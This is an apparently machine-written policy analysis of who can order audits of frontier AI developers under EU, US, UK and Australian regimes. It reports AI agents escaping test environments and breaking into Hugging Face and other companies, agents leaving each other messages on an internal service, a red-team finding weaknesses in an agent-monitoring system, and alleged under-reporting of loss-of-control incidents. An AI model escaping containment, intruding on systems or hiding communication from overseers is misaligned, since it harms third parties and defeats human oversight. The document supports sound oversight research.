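# Who may order audits of frontier AI developers when a safety regulator fails to act

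## What an ordered audit is and when a regulator has failed to act

An ordered audit is an independent examination of a company that a public body imposes for a stated reason. In artificial intelligence, the companies concerned are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. The first-line regulator normally decides whether to look into a suspected safety problem. It may decline, take so long that the answer no longer matters, or find that it has no power to act. Whether someone else can then have the developer audited depends on local law and on what counts as an audit and as a failure to act. A regulator that turns down a weak complaint to pursue a strong one has not failed to act.

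### What an audit examines

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define frontier AI as any general-purpose model or system that performs no more than a year behind the best available on a broad set of capability tests. They count a firm as a frontier developer if it trains such systems from scratch or significantly extends them, for instance through further training, but not if it only builds a product on someone else's model. Statutes more often set thresholds of computing power, revenue or spending, which are easier to administer but can become outdated. Some early rules counted only the computing power used in pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, and became less meaningful as developers put more computing power into later training and into running the finished model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan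 (2025) argue that statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. An ordered audit fits that approach because the order binds a company.

Auditors, as Brundage and colleagues use the term, verify a developer's claims about safety and security, such as how much computing power a training run used. They also evaluate the developer's systems and practices against a standard, which may be its own safety policy, a regulation or good industry practice. Both tasks require non-public information and cover the whole company, including models that only its own staff use, the security of its hardware and how its managers decide on releases.

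Auditors need more access to reach greater certainty, and Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, a small team spends a few weeks testing versions of one system through an API (an interface that lets outside software query a model), reads a limited set of internal documents and takes most of the company's statements on trust. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that this costs $300,000 to $600,000. The second level takes months and costs perhaps a million dollars or more. Auditors get partial access to the models' internals, samples of training logs and records of past incidents, and they interview staff in several departments. The third level gives them full access over several years and authority to examine anything, and the fourth aims to catch a company that is actively trying to deceive them. Neither of the top two levels was feasible in January 2026.

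That gap matters more for ordered audits than for most, because suspicion of deliberate concealment is an obvious reason to order one. The two feasible levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness but are less likely to catch concealment. The proposal also assumes that auditor and company cooperate, with time to fix problems before publication. An ordered audit can't rely on that goodwill, so the order needs legal force or a consequence for refusing. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw adverse inferences when a company withholds access without adequate justification.

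The kind of access an auditor needs also depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho simulated three audits, varying the auditor's access to the model's internals, number of queries and computing power. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people. Access to the internals was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Both of these audits used small models that the researchers had trained themselves, so the effects may not carry over to a frontier system. Still, whoever drafts an order should probably decide what question the audit must answer before deciding what access to require.

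### Voluntary, recurring and ordered audits

The word "audit" covers several arrangements that differ in who decides whether the examination takes place. In a voluntary assessment, the developer decides. In March 2026, one staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first "embedded" assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, in which outsiders get roughly the access of an employee. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised more of these assessments, but each company still negotiates the terms.

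A recurring audit is one that the law requires at fixed intervals, regardless of the evidence. Charnock and colleagues report that Illinois' SB 315 requires the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with the relevant section. If this annual duty is the only one, an incident in February does not bring forward an audit due in November.

An ordered audit begins when a public body has a reason to doubt a particular developer. The order names the developer and the reason, and the developer cannot simply decline. Researchers differ on who should do the work. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, want public bodies directly involved in the most safety-critical tests of models, especially tests of their internals, and think private firms under public oversight may handle governance and security audits more efficiently.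 Brundage and colleagues would have private organizations do most of the work. Both views allow a public authority to order an audit that a private team carries out.

A full investigation goes further than an audit. Officials use compulsory powers to gather evidence so they can decide whether the company broke the law, and the result can be a penalty or a restriction on what the company may do. An audit produces findings, which may supply evidence for an investigation or show that none is needed.

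Charnock and colleagues want incidents to prompt targeted investigations, but a review that starts under an agreement between developer and evaluator is voluntary, not ordered, however serious the incident. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes an internal audit unit that has wide access and reports to the company's own board. Such a unit may be useful, but it is not independent of the company.

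### How a regulator fails to act

Suppose an employee of a frontier developer sends the regulator computer logs that appear to show AI agents leaving a closed test environment and reaching outside machines, and the regulator writes back that it will not investigate. An override is another body's power to start the examination despite the regulator's decision. An express refusal is the easiest case for an override because the regulator has made a dated decision, and a second body can look at the same logs and decide differently.

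The regulator may instead acknowledge the logs and say nothing more for eight months. An override can remedy delay too, if the law sets a deadline after which silence counts as refusal. Without a deadline, the regulator can keep saying that it is still considering the matter, and the developer may meanwhile replace the model and discard the records.

An investigation too narrow to answer the question is harder to spot. The clearest example is a voluntary inquiry rather than a regulator's. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Goyal and colleagues, in the only outside investigation, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from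 their report. Charnock and colleagues add that the team had no direct access to relevant infrastructure data and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for substantial parts of the analysis.

The researchers may have answered their seven questions well, but a regulator that investigated on the same terms and stopped there would know little about the developer's other systems. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for this kind of mistake, in which someone treats a sound finding about one component as a finding about the whole company. For example, auditors might approve the flagship product without ever seeing an internal tool that has broader permissions. An override helps here if the second body may set its own scope. If that body may act only when the regulator has refused to investigate, even a narrow inquiry by the regulator would block it.

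The same breach shows how a regulator can lack the legal power to act. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues explain that the breach did not qualify, because the definition centres on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. This is a duty to report, not a power to investigate, but a regulator whose investigative powers depended on the same definition would have had to decline the case. That decision would have been correct, so telling the regulator to reconsider would achieve nothing. Unless another body has its own power over the developer, the remedy is legislation.

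The last form of inaction is a lack of staff or expertise. A regulator with a dozen generalists can have the employee's logs and every legal power it needs, but still be unable to interpret the logs. Stein and colleagues estimate that auditing advanced AI could take hundreds of public employees in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union, though they acknowledge that the estimate is rough. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the dedicated safety-evaluation workforce across specialised nonprofits and government-backed institutes is probably only a few hundred people. On those figures, one large regulator could need most of that workforce. The policy proposal *From Principles to Rules* therefore combines close oversight of developers with an urgent effort to build regulatory capacity.

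An override does not create the capacity to carry out an audit, and it changes nothing if nobody has the legal power or the skill to do so. A minister's office will usually know less about AI agents than the regulator it overrules, so the order has to come with money and authority to hire outside auditors, and those auditors have to exist. Many people who could do the work now depend on developers' goodwill for access, and sometimes on their money, so independent auditors are scarce.

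### Why regulators may say no

A regulator with discretion may choose which cases to pursue and how hard. This discretion is partly justified by scarcity, since a specialist who spends a week on one developer's logs can't spend it on another's. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, gives reasons that would hold even for a well-staffed regulator. He defends supervision, an approach with roots in banking that gives officials wide powers to gather information and wide discretion over how to use it. They can read internal documents, sit in on meetings and question employees at any level. They can then respond with informal advice, a demand for changes or a delay to a launch, depending on how serious the problem looks. Fixed rules would quickly go out of date in such a fast-moving field.

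A supervisor may know in confidence that the developer has already fixed the vulnerability described in a complaint, but be unable to say so publicly without showing attackers where it was. Wills also expects companies to share more when candour earns them lighter treatment. This is an argument against easy overrides. If any refusal to act could lead to an audit by a body that had heard none of the background, a company would have less reason to confide in its supervisor, and the supervisor would learn less.

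In his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills would allow supervision only where no other approach can meet the objective, the objective outweighs the danger of giving officials discretion, and supervision could work. He thinks frontier AI meets these conditions. The dangers he lists include arbitrary decisions and a drift towards deference, which he calls a weak form of capture and considers particularly likely when industry pays much better than government. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, describe regulatory capture as industry co-opting regulation so that it puts private welfare above public welfare. Brundage and colleagues point to the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a case where excessive self-certification and deference let commercial pressure override safety.

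A regulator can be timid even when industry has no influence over it. Its officials may fear losing in court, or looking foolish in front of engineers who know the system better than they do. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a regulator is captured, timid or overworked, because in each case it can send the same letter saying that the matter is not a priority at present. The confidentiality that supervision depends on also keeps them from finding out the reason.

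### Telling a priority decision from a failure

Because a regulator's motives are hard to prove, a usable test has to look at its conduct. The test below is a working tool, not a statement of any country's law.

| What to look at | Signs of a defensible decision | Signs of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons given | The regulator says what it weighed and what other work came first | No reasons, or a formula that would fit any complaint |
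| Evidence considered | It examined the material and checked the developer's account against something else | It left key material unread, or took the developer's word |
| Time taken | It decided while the evidence was fresh and the risk could still be reduced | It stayed silent until the model or the records had changed |
| Consistency | It treated similar incidents alike, or can explain the difference | A comparable incident at another developer led to an inquiry |

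Whether the regulator examined the evidence should carry the most weight, because even well-written reasons are worth little if it never did. If it did, and gave reasons that fit what it found, another body should be slow to intervene merely because it would have chosen differently. If the reasons rest on confidential information, the regulator can give them privately to whoever reviews the decision, so confidentiality does not excuse a failure to give reasons. How strong the evidence must be before a regulator should act is a separate question.

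A regulator's delay should be measured against the industry's pace. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major model release roughly every 110 days, so two could occur during eight months of inaction. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Consistency is the weakest of the four signs for now, because there are few frontier developers and few incidents to compare. A regulator's published priorities can substitute for the missing precedents.

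The table applies differently when a regulator lacks power or staff. "We have no power over this company" may be a complete and honest reason, and a regulator that gives it promptly has not failed, though the public is no safer. If the regulator takes months to say so, it has failed, because the complainant could have gone elsewhere sooner.

Two regulators might handle the employee's logs differently. One closes the case after three weeks, and its file shows that it obtained the developer's network records, found that the agents had reached only a harmless test server, and moved its two specialists to a suspected theft of model weights, the files that make up a trained model. The other asks the developer for a statement, receives a reassuring one, and tells the employee five months later that it does not comment on operational matters. The first regulator's decision might still be wrong,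 but there is little reason to override it. The second regulator never tested the developer's account and gave no reason for stopping, which is enough to justify asking another body to investigate, even if the logs turn out to show nothing harmful.

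## Who can order an audit of a frontier developer now

In most countries, an employee who gives a regulator computer logs and gets no proper answer has no other body to turn to, and some countries have no first-line regulator. Of the regimes described here, only the European Union's clearly allows a public body to examine a frontier model without the developer's consent. American states rely on incident reports and scheduled audits, and the federal government relies on a voluntary agreement. At the end of November 2026, the United Kingdom and Australia had only proposals.

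### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission also depended on developers' goodwill until the summer of 2026. In May, OpenAI offered it access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, but Anthropic had not given it access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI ...* reports that the Commission's spokesman avoided a journalist's question about whether it had requested access to Mythos. By the end of July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three companies during security tests. Both developers had told the Commission privately before going public. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official who said the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally".

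The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. A law firm's briefing on Mondaq describes the steps.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can send a developer a binding request for information. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information wanted, set a deadline and warn of fines. It can cover anything needed to show that the developer complies with its duties. For models that could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls "systemic risk", those duties include adversarial testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and protection against cyberattack, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. Models released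 before August 2025 have a transition period, so the release date affects what the AI Office can enforce.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a formal warning, called a qualified alert, from the Act's scientific panel. The Office can then require the developer to correct problems and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. A developer that ignores a request, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

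The AI Office can start an evaluation without proving a breach if the developer's answers leave it unable to tell whether the company complies, so a vague reply makes an evaluation more likely. But the same officials decide whether to send the request and whether the answers are good enough. If they never ask, or accept an inadequate reply, neither article requires them to go further.

An Article 92 evaluation is also narrower than an audit of a company because it examines a model. For AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot, Article 75a lets officials inspect premises and interview people. Mondaq describes no equivalent powers for the models themselves. That could be a serious gap in a case like the employee's, where the answer may depend on what staff knew and when. The AI Office could ask for the incident records, but it would have to rely on the developer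 to produce them.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026. Mondaq reports that one set asked about safety, security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the Office. Arab 48, however, reports that the Commission was reviewing answers about safety and security from more than 30 firms. Mondaq's account is probably more reliable, because it is more detailed and distinguishes the two sets of requests. If it is correct, the figure of 30 mostly reflects a dispute about copyright and transparency, and the number of developers that have had to answer questions about safety is unknown.

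In October the Commission named two of the companies it was looking into, Anthropic and OpenAI. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the inquiry at a summit in Dublin. She also called a meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October. Punto Informatico, an Italian technology news site, reports that the AI Office asked both companies about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The August safety requests covered the same subjects, so the news reports may partly describe those requests.

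The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查，若认定违反 AI 法案最高罚全球 3% 营业额* that the AI Office acted because the two companies' voluntary explanations did not account for the seriousness of the incidents. The site also says that in mid-October the Office was still gathering evidence and had announced no breach or penalty. If the Office judges the formal answers insufficient too, it can move to an evaluation.

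### The dispute over models still in testing

The incidents at both companies happened during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers that stage. Some say it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Virkkunen has said more broadly that the rules cover a model's life cycle.

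The official's reading covers the Hugging Face breach but would exclude many near misses. Suppose a developer's staff catch an agent just before it escapes its test environment to a server in Frankfurt. On this reading, the AI Office could not apply the rules because nothing left the test environment, although the attempt might reveal as much about the model as a successful escape. The reading also makes jurisdiction depend on where the agent went, which often takes an investigation to find out.

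Virkkunen and the official may disagree less than they seem to. Once a developer puts a model on the EU market, its duties could cover how it tested that model beforehand. A model used only by the developer's own staff would still fall outside the Act until it caused trouble in Europe. Punto Informatico suggests that the Commission's broad interpretation could lead to its first legal disputes with the companies. Until a court rules, a developer can dispute whether the AI Office has the right to ask. Newer proposals in California, the United Kingdom and Australia would avoid much of this argument because they expressly cover development as well as release.

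If the AI Office does nothing, no other regulator appears able to take over its role under the Act. National authorities enforce the rules for other AI systems but do not supervise the developers of general-purpose models. A business that builds a product on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office under Article 89(2). A well-supported complaint can give the Office grounds to open an inquiry, but the Office decides whether to open one.

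### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but its definition of these incidents did not cover the Hugging Face breach. Two newer laws concern who may audit. SB 813 establishes a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. As Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes them, neither law gives an official the power to order an audit of a particular company.

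Governor Gavin Newsom published much more ambitious recommendations on 18 November 2026. Under them, the state would set baseline safety standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would also need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

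The independent testing would be a standing duty for every company. It would produce far more evidence than California gets now, some of it before release, but it wouldn't let an official choose a question and demand an answer. An official who had the employee's logs could use the shutdown power only in an emergency, and the logs alone may not show whether there is one. An ordered audit is meant to find that out, so California would do well to add the power to order audits before, or at least alongside, the power to shut a model down.

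New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents. It also places an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to report or makes false statements, and a lawsuit may bring out the facts. But a developer could report an incident promptly and truthfully without knowing why it happened. The state would then need someone to examine the developer's systems, and penalties for bad reporting don't provide for that.

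Illinois comes closest to requiring real audits. Annual audits under its SB 315 begin in 2028, but the developer hires the auditor and the statute sets what the audits cover. A public official with the power to order an audit for cause would decide when it starts and what it examines, and could choose an auditor with the skills to investigate the particular incident.

Annual audits can still help a regulator investigate. An auditor who returns every year learns how the company keeps its records and can notice when they change, and a bad report is good evidence that a closer look is needed. But an auditor checking general compliance might spend very little time on a particular incident, and an incident in 2027 would happen before the first audit.

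### Federal commitments and the FRONTIER Act

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. The White House and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to a set of them on 29 September 2026. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, lists four. Each company must have "robust internal controls" to monitor its models and an internal team with the authority to implement those controls. It must also hire an external auditor to evaluate how it has carried out both commitments, and an independent board committee must oversee the team and review the auditor's reports.

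The company picks the auditor, who needs no government licence. Cato regards this as a strength because licensing can be slow and rigid. But nobody outside the company can replace a weak auditor or broaden the audit, which only checks whether the company has adopted its controls and empowered its team. A company could pass both checks and still have a model that regularly got past the controls.

No official can order an audit under these commitments, and the government has only indirect leverage. Because the promises are public, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might act against a company that breaks them. This wouldn't apply to a developer that never signed. Cato notes that the document doesn't settle who decides whether controls are robust, what sanctions the government may impose, or whether a favourable audit protects a company from legal action.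 It worries that this gives the executive too much freedom to punish companies. Anyone seeking an audit has the opposite problem, because no agency has a defined duty or procedure to invoke.

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would require some developers to be audited. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors from both parties. Any company that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need an annual independent audit. One with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessment. About five companies are that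 large. Losing control of a model would count as an incident even if nobody was harmed, so the bill would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach.

One commentator objects that the bill requires reports but gives the government no power to investigate them and obliges nobody to act on them. The lack of investigative power is the more serious problem. On this reading, a report need contain only the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, and the developer could refuse if the Under Secretary asked for the logs. The Commerce Department could later require fuller reports by rule, but a federal agency can issue subpoenas only if Congress has given it that power. Auditors and verification organisations would see more than the Under Secretary, but the developer would hire them, and only the larger developers would need them.

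On the commentator's own account of the bill, a verification organisation would have to refer a suspected catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The claim that nobody would have to act is therefore too broad, though it holds for public officials, because the Secretary could decide to do nothing. For developers below the top group, there would be no duty to refer, and the Under Secretary could file away an alarming report without telling the Secretary.

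Under the bill's one strong power, the Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, at first for 45 days and then for 90. The bill sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. As with California's shutdown proposal, officials would need strong evidence before they could act and would have little power to collect it. If the Secretary declined to act, no other federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on grounds of catastrophic risk.

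If passed, the bill would also displace state rules on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, and the sponsors' summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. If Illinois later gave an official the power to order an audit for cause, a developer would have a good argument that federal law had displaced that power too.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's expert testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), has no legal power to test frontier models. The government set up what is now AISI in November 2023, and it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill.

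Other British regulators can't make up for this. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes many regulators responsible for some AI harms and no single body to coordinate them. The committee's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI*, adds that regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to stop releases that pose unacceptable risks. If an employee took the logs to one of these regulators, it might listen sympathetically but not inspect the developer.

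Voluntary access can disappear quickly, as events in 2026 showed. In May AISI was the only public body in Europe that had tested Anthropic's Mythos directly. At the start of September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access beforehand, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a Commons committee that no organisation outside the United States had received it. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold three new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* relays the report without confirmation from either company. AISI did not lose all access, as it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

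If Politico is right, a developer may be willing to cooperate and still turn AISI away because the American government has asked it to. A British statute wouldn't remove that conflict, but it could make examination a condition of selling in Britain. That would give the company a reason to resist the American request and the British government something to negotiate with.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including no statutory access to models, no independent checks on safety claims and no power to halt deployment. The committee concludes that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ". The most awkward case for AISI would be finding a serious problem in a model that the developer then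 releases anyway.

A House of Commons select committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, developers of designated high-risk systems would have to substantiate their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. A statutory regulator, separate from AISI, could require developers to have their safety claims independently verified. It could also order developers to pause high-risk training or tests, hold back or ban a release, and suspend a service whose risks the developer could not control. AISI would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide what risks society should accept.

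This is the most useful of the proposed designs because the regulator could start with something less drastic than a shutdown. An official who could not tell whether the employee's logs were alarming could require verification first, then pause training if the result was bad. A bill would still have to specify whether suspicion alone is enough to require verification. A new capability would trigger an assessment, but the logs might concern a model that has not changed for months. None of the powers the Society describes would let ministers or anyone else order verification after the regulator had refused.

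At the end of November, the government's public position was still that developers should cooperate voluntarily. Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham: We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also wants an international agreement that lets independent experts check how developers manage risks. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, questioned Burnham on 30 November. Burnham called that day "the start of a new conversation about AI", according to *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Companies can decline the offer of evaluation, so for the moment nobody in Britain can order one.

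### Australia's proposed regulator

Australia's government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate safety duties for frontier developers and propose a new regulator to enforce them. The announcement followed an inquiry into an OpenAI agent that had reached files behind an old Medicare statistics portal. Companies would have to keep security controls at every stage of development and deployment, manage serious risks, report incidents rapidly and publish their safety frameworks. Ministers promised "significant penalties" for those that do not comply, according to iTnews, an Australian technology news site. The rules would cover every frontier company that wishes to operate in Australia, wherever it is based.

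Companies would also have to "allow independent evaluation of their models". This wording leaves open who may request the evaluation. If Australia's regulator can insist on one whenever it has doubts, it will have something close to a power to order audits. If developers only have to admit an outside evaluator on terms they negotiate, the duty will add little to the voluntary assessments they already permit. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists as open questions what this requirement involves, how a frontier company is defined, and what "serious risk" means. The government has published no draft legislation or starting date.

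Another open question is how far the government may use a company's own disclosures against it. A parliamentary committee advised ministers in October to extend "limited use protections", which restrict the use of voluntarily disclosed information in enforcement action. The November announcement does not mention them, although the government has separately agreed to explore similar protections. Such protections should encourage companies to be candid, for the reasons Wills gives in defending confidential supervision. The drafters will have to decide whether protected information can still justify an evaluation. If it cannot, developers that report their incidents more fully could become harder to examine.

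### Whether anyone can overrule a refusal

None of these regimes appears to expressly let anyone override a refusal to investigate. British law and the White House commitments give no one the power to order an examination, so there is no refusal to override. The EU gives that power to one office. Australia has not yet written its law, so it could still include an override. The nearest examples are ministerial powers in Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and in Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that never became law.

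| Regime | Who may demand information | Who may order or conduct an examination | On what condition | If that body does not act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | The Commission, through the AI Office | The AI Office | Insufficient answers, or a need to investigate systemic risk | No override apparent; national authorities do not supervise model developers |
| California, in force | The state receives incident reports | No power to order an audit for cause apparent | Not applicable | No override apparent |
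| New York, from January 2027 | The state receives incident reports | No power to order an audit for cause apparent | Not applicable | No override apparent |
| Illinois, audits from 2028 | The developer's own auditor | The developer must hire an auditor | Every year, whatever the evidence | No override apparent; the next annual audit still takes place |
| White House commitments, voluntary | Nobody has a defined power | The developer hires an auditor | The developer has signed | The FTC might act on a broken promise |
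| FRONTIER Act, a bill | The Under Secretary would receive incident reports but reportedly could not demand more | Larger developers would hire auditors | Every year, with continuing assessment for the largest | No other federal official could restrict a model for catastrophic risk |
| UK, current position | Nobody can compel a developer to share a model | AISI, by invitation | The developer agrees | Nobody can order an examination |
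| UK, Commons committee's proposal | Independent evaluators would have a right of access | A new regulator could require verification | Designation as high-risk; a material change triggers reassessment | No override proposed |
| Australia, government proposal | The government would receive incident reports | Independent evaluators; who could send them is undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

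## What evidence should justify an audit, and how competition cases differ

Under section 131 of the UK's Enterprise Act 2002, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) may begin a long, compulsory inquiry by making a market investigation reference if it has reasonable grounds for suspecting that a feature of a UK market prevents, restricts or distorts competition. The CMA doesn't need to show that anyone broke the law. A statute on frontier AI could borrow this standard, but the evidence that usually meets it in competition cases has few equivalents in AI safety.

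### The competition test

A "feature" can be the structure of the market, the conduct of companies that buy or sell in it, or the conduct of their customers. Conduct includes a failure to act, even an unintentional one. The government's explanatory notes to Part 4 of the Enterprise Act 2002 give the example of a market where a few large firms supply almost all of it and follow each other's prices without any agreement, while new firms struggle to enter. This pattern is a reason to inquire even though no firm has clearly broken a rule.

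The CMA also applies four criteria of its own. It refers a market only if no other power would deal with the problem better, binding promises from the companies would not be a better solution, the suspected problem is large enough, and there is a reasonable chance of finding a remedy. Even then it may decline, because section 131 allows it to refer a market but does not require it to. Section 132 gives ministers a reserve power to make a reference based on the same suspicion. The four criteria first appeared in the Office of Fair Trading's guidance, *Market investigation references* (OFT511, 2006), and remained almost unchanged when new guidance from the CMA (2026) replaced it on 3 February 2026.

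The government has proposed replacing market studies and market investigations with a single-phase review, according to the CMA's *Update on our approach to market interventions* (2026). That could change the procedure for applying the test.

Officials usually look at five kinds of evidence:

- **Prices.** In a competitive market, prices respond to costs and demand. A steady rise is suspicious only if costs have not risen too.
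- **Margins.** Profits well above a normal return, sustained over years, suggest that rivals are not putting pressure on a firm.
- **Market shares.** High and stable shares suggest market power, but three firms with 30 per cent each may still be fighting hard if customers keep moving between them.
- **Entry.** If new firms can't get into the market or grow once they are there, the established ones have less to fear.
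- **Switching.** Customers who find it hard to compare offers or change supplier give firms little reason to improve.

None of these is conclusive alone. The Office of Fair Trading warned that profits in fast-changing industries are "lumpy", so figures from a single period can mislead. But it thought that officials need not reach firm conclusions before making a reference, and that extensive research at that stage would be inappropriate because the investigation would do that research. The same reasoning applies to audits, because a regulator that had to prove a model was faulty before sending in auditors would need the audit's findings to justify ordering it.

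### How AI safety evidence differs

Section 131 covers markets in which something is already restricting competition. Officials may have to infer the cause, but they can examine the prices customers have paid and the profits firms have made. An AI model can have a serious fault that has not yet harmed anyone, perhaps because nobody has given it a task that exposes the fault. The test for an audit therefore has to be whether there are reasonable grounds to suspect a serious fault, even if it has caused no harm.

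The harm may also be much worse than in a competition case, and harder to undo. The CMA can still end overcharging after customers have overpaid for another year, but no order will bring back copies of a model's stolen weights. Under its guidance, the CMA considers a reference unlikely to be justified if the problem clearly relates to a one-off incident and nothing else about the market causes concern. That part of the guidance suits AI poorly, because a one-off safety incident may be the only warning before a worse one.

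In a competition case, customers, rivals and suppliers each hold some of the evidence, and many of them want to complain. A frontier developer holds most of the evidence about its own models. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had told investigators of more than 80. No court has tested the allegation. If it is right, anyone relying on public reports knew of at most about a third of the incidents.

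A victim may hold some evidence too. Hugging Face, for example, reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents that attacked it. But if an agent stays inside the developer's network, nobody else will have traces of what it did.

Competition evidence, such as last year's prices, is still useful at the end of a long inquiry. The CMA has up to 12 months for a market study and 18 for an investigation, which it can extend by six. Records of an AI system can disappear within days, even when nobody is trying to hide them. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages on an internal software service. When OpenAI's security team rebuilt that service in early July, it cleared the messages. Other records evidently survived, since OpenAI later published a timeline that begins in May. But *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026)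 reports that the attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records on 4 August, about four weeks after the rebuild. A regulator should need much weaker evidence to order a company to keep its records than to order an audit, because the burden is smaller and the loss may be permanent.

Finally, a market investigation examines a whole market, while an ordered audit examines one company. The wording of section 131 can cover one firm's conduct, but the Office of Fair Trading did not intend to refer a market on that basis alone. An audit order places the cost and the suspicion on a single developer, so the evidence should point specifically to that developer. Some faults are common to the industry. Meta and Anthropic, for example, have both disclosed that their models hacked real systems during tests. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's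 spokesperson said that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. That is a fair argument for studying the whole industry as well, but it gives little reason not to examine a company whose agents are known to have broken into another firm.

### The Hugging Face breach: who knew what, and when

The breach is the best-documented case for judging what a regulator could have known. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds the June alert from the company's technical report.

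| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could have known |
|---|---|---|
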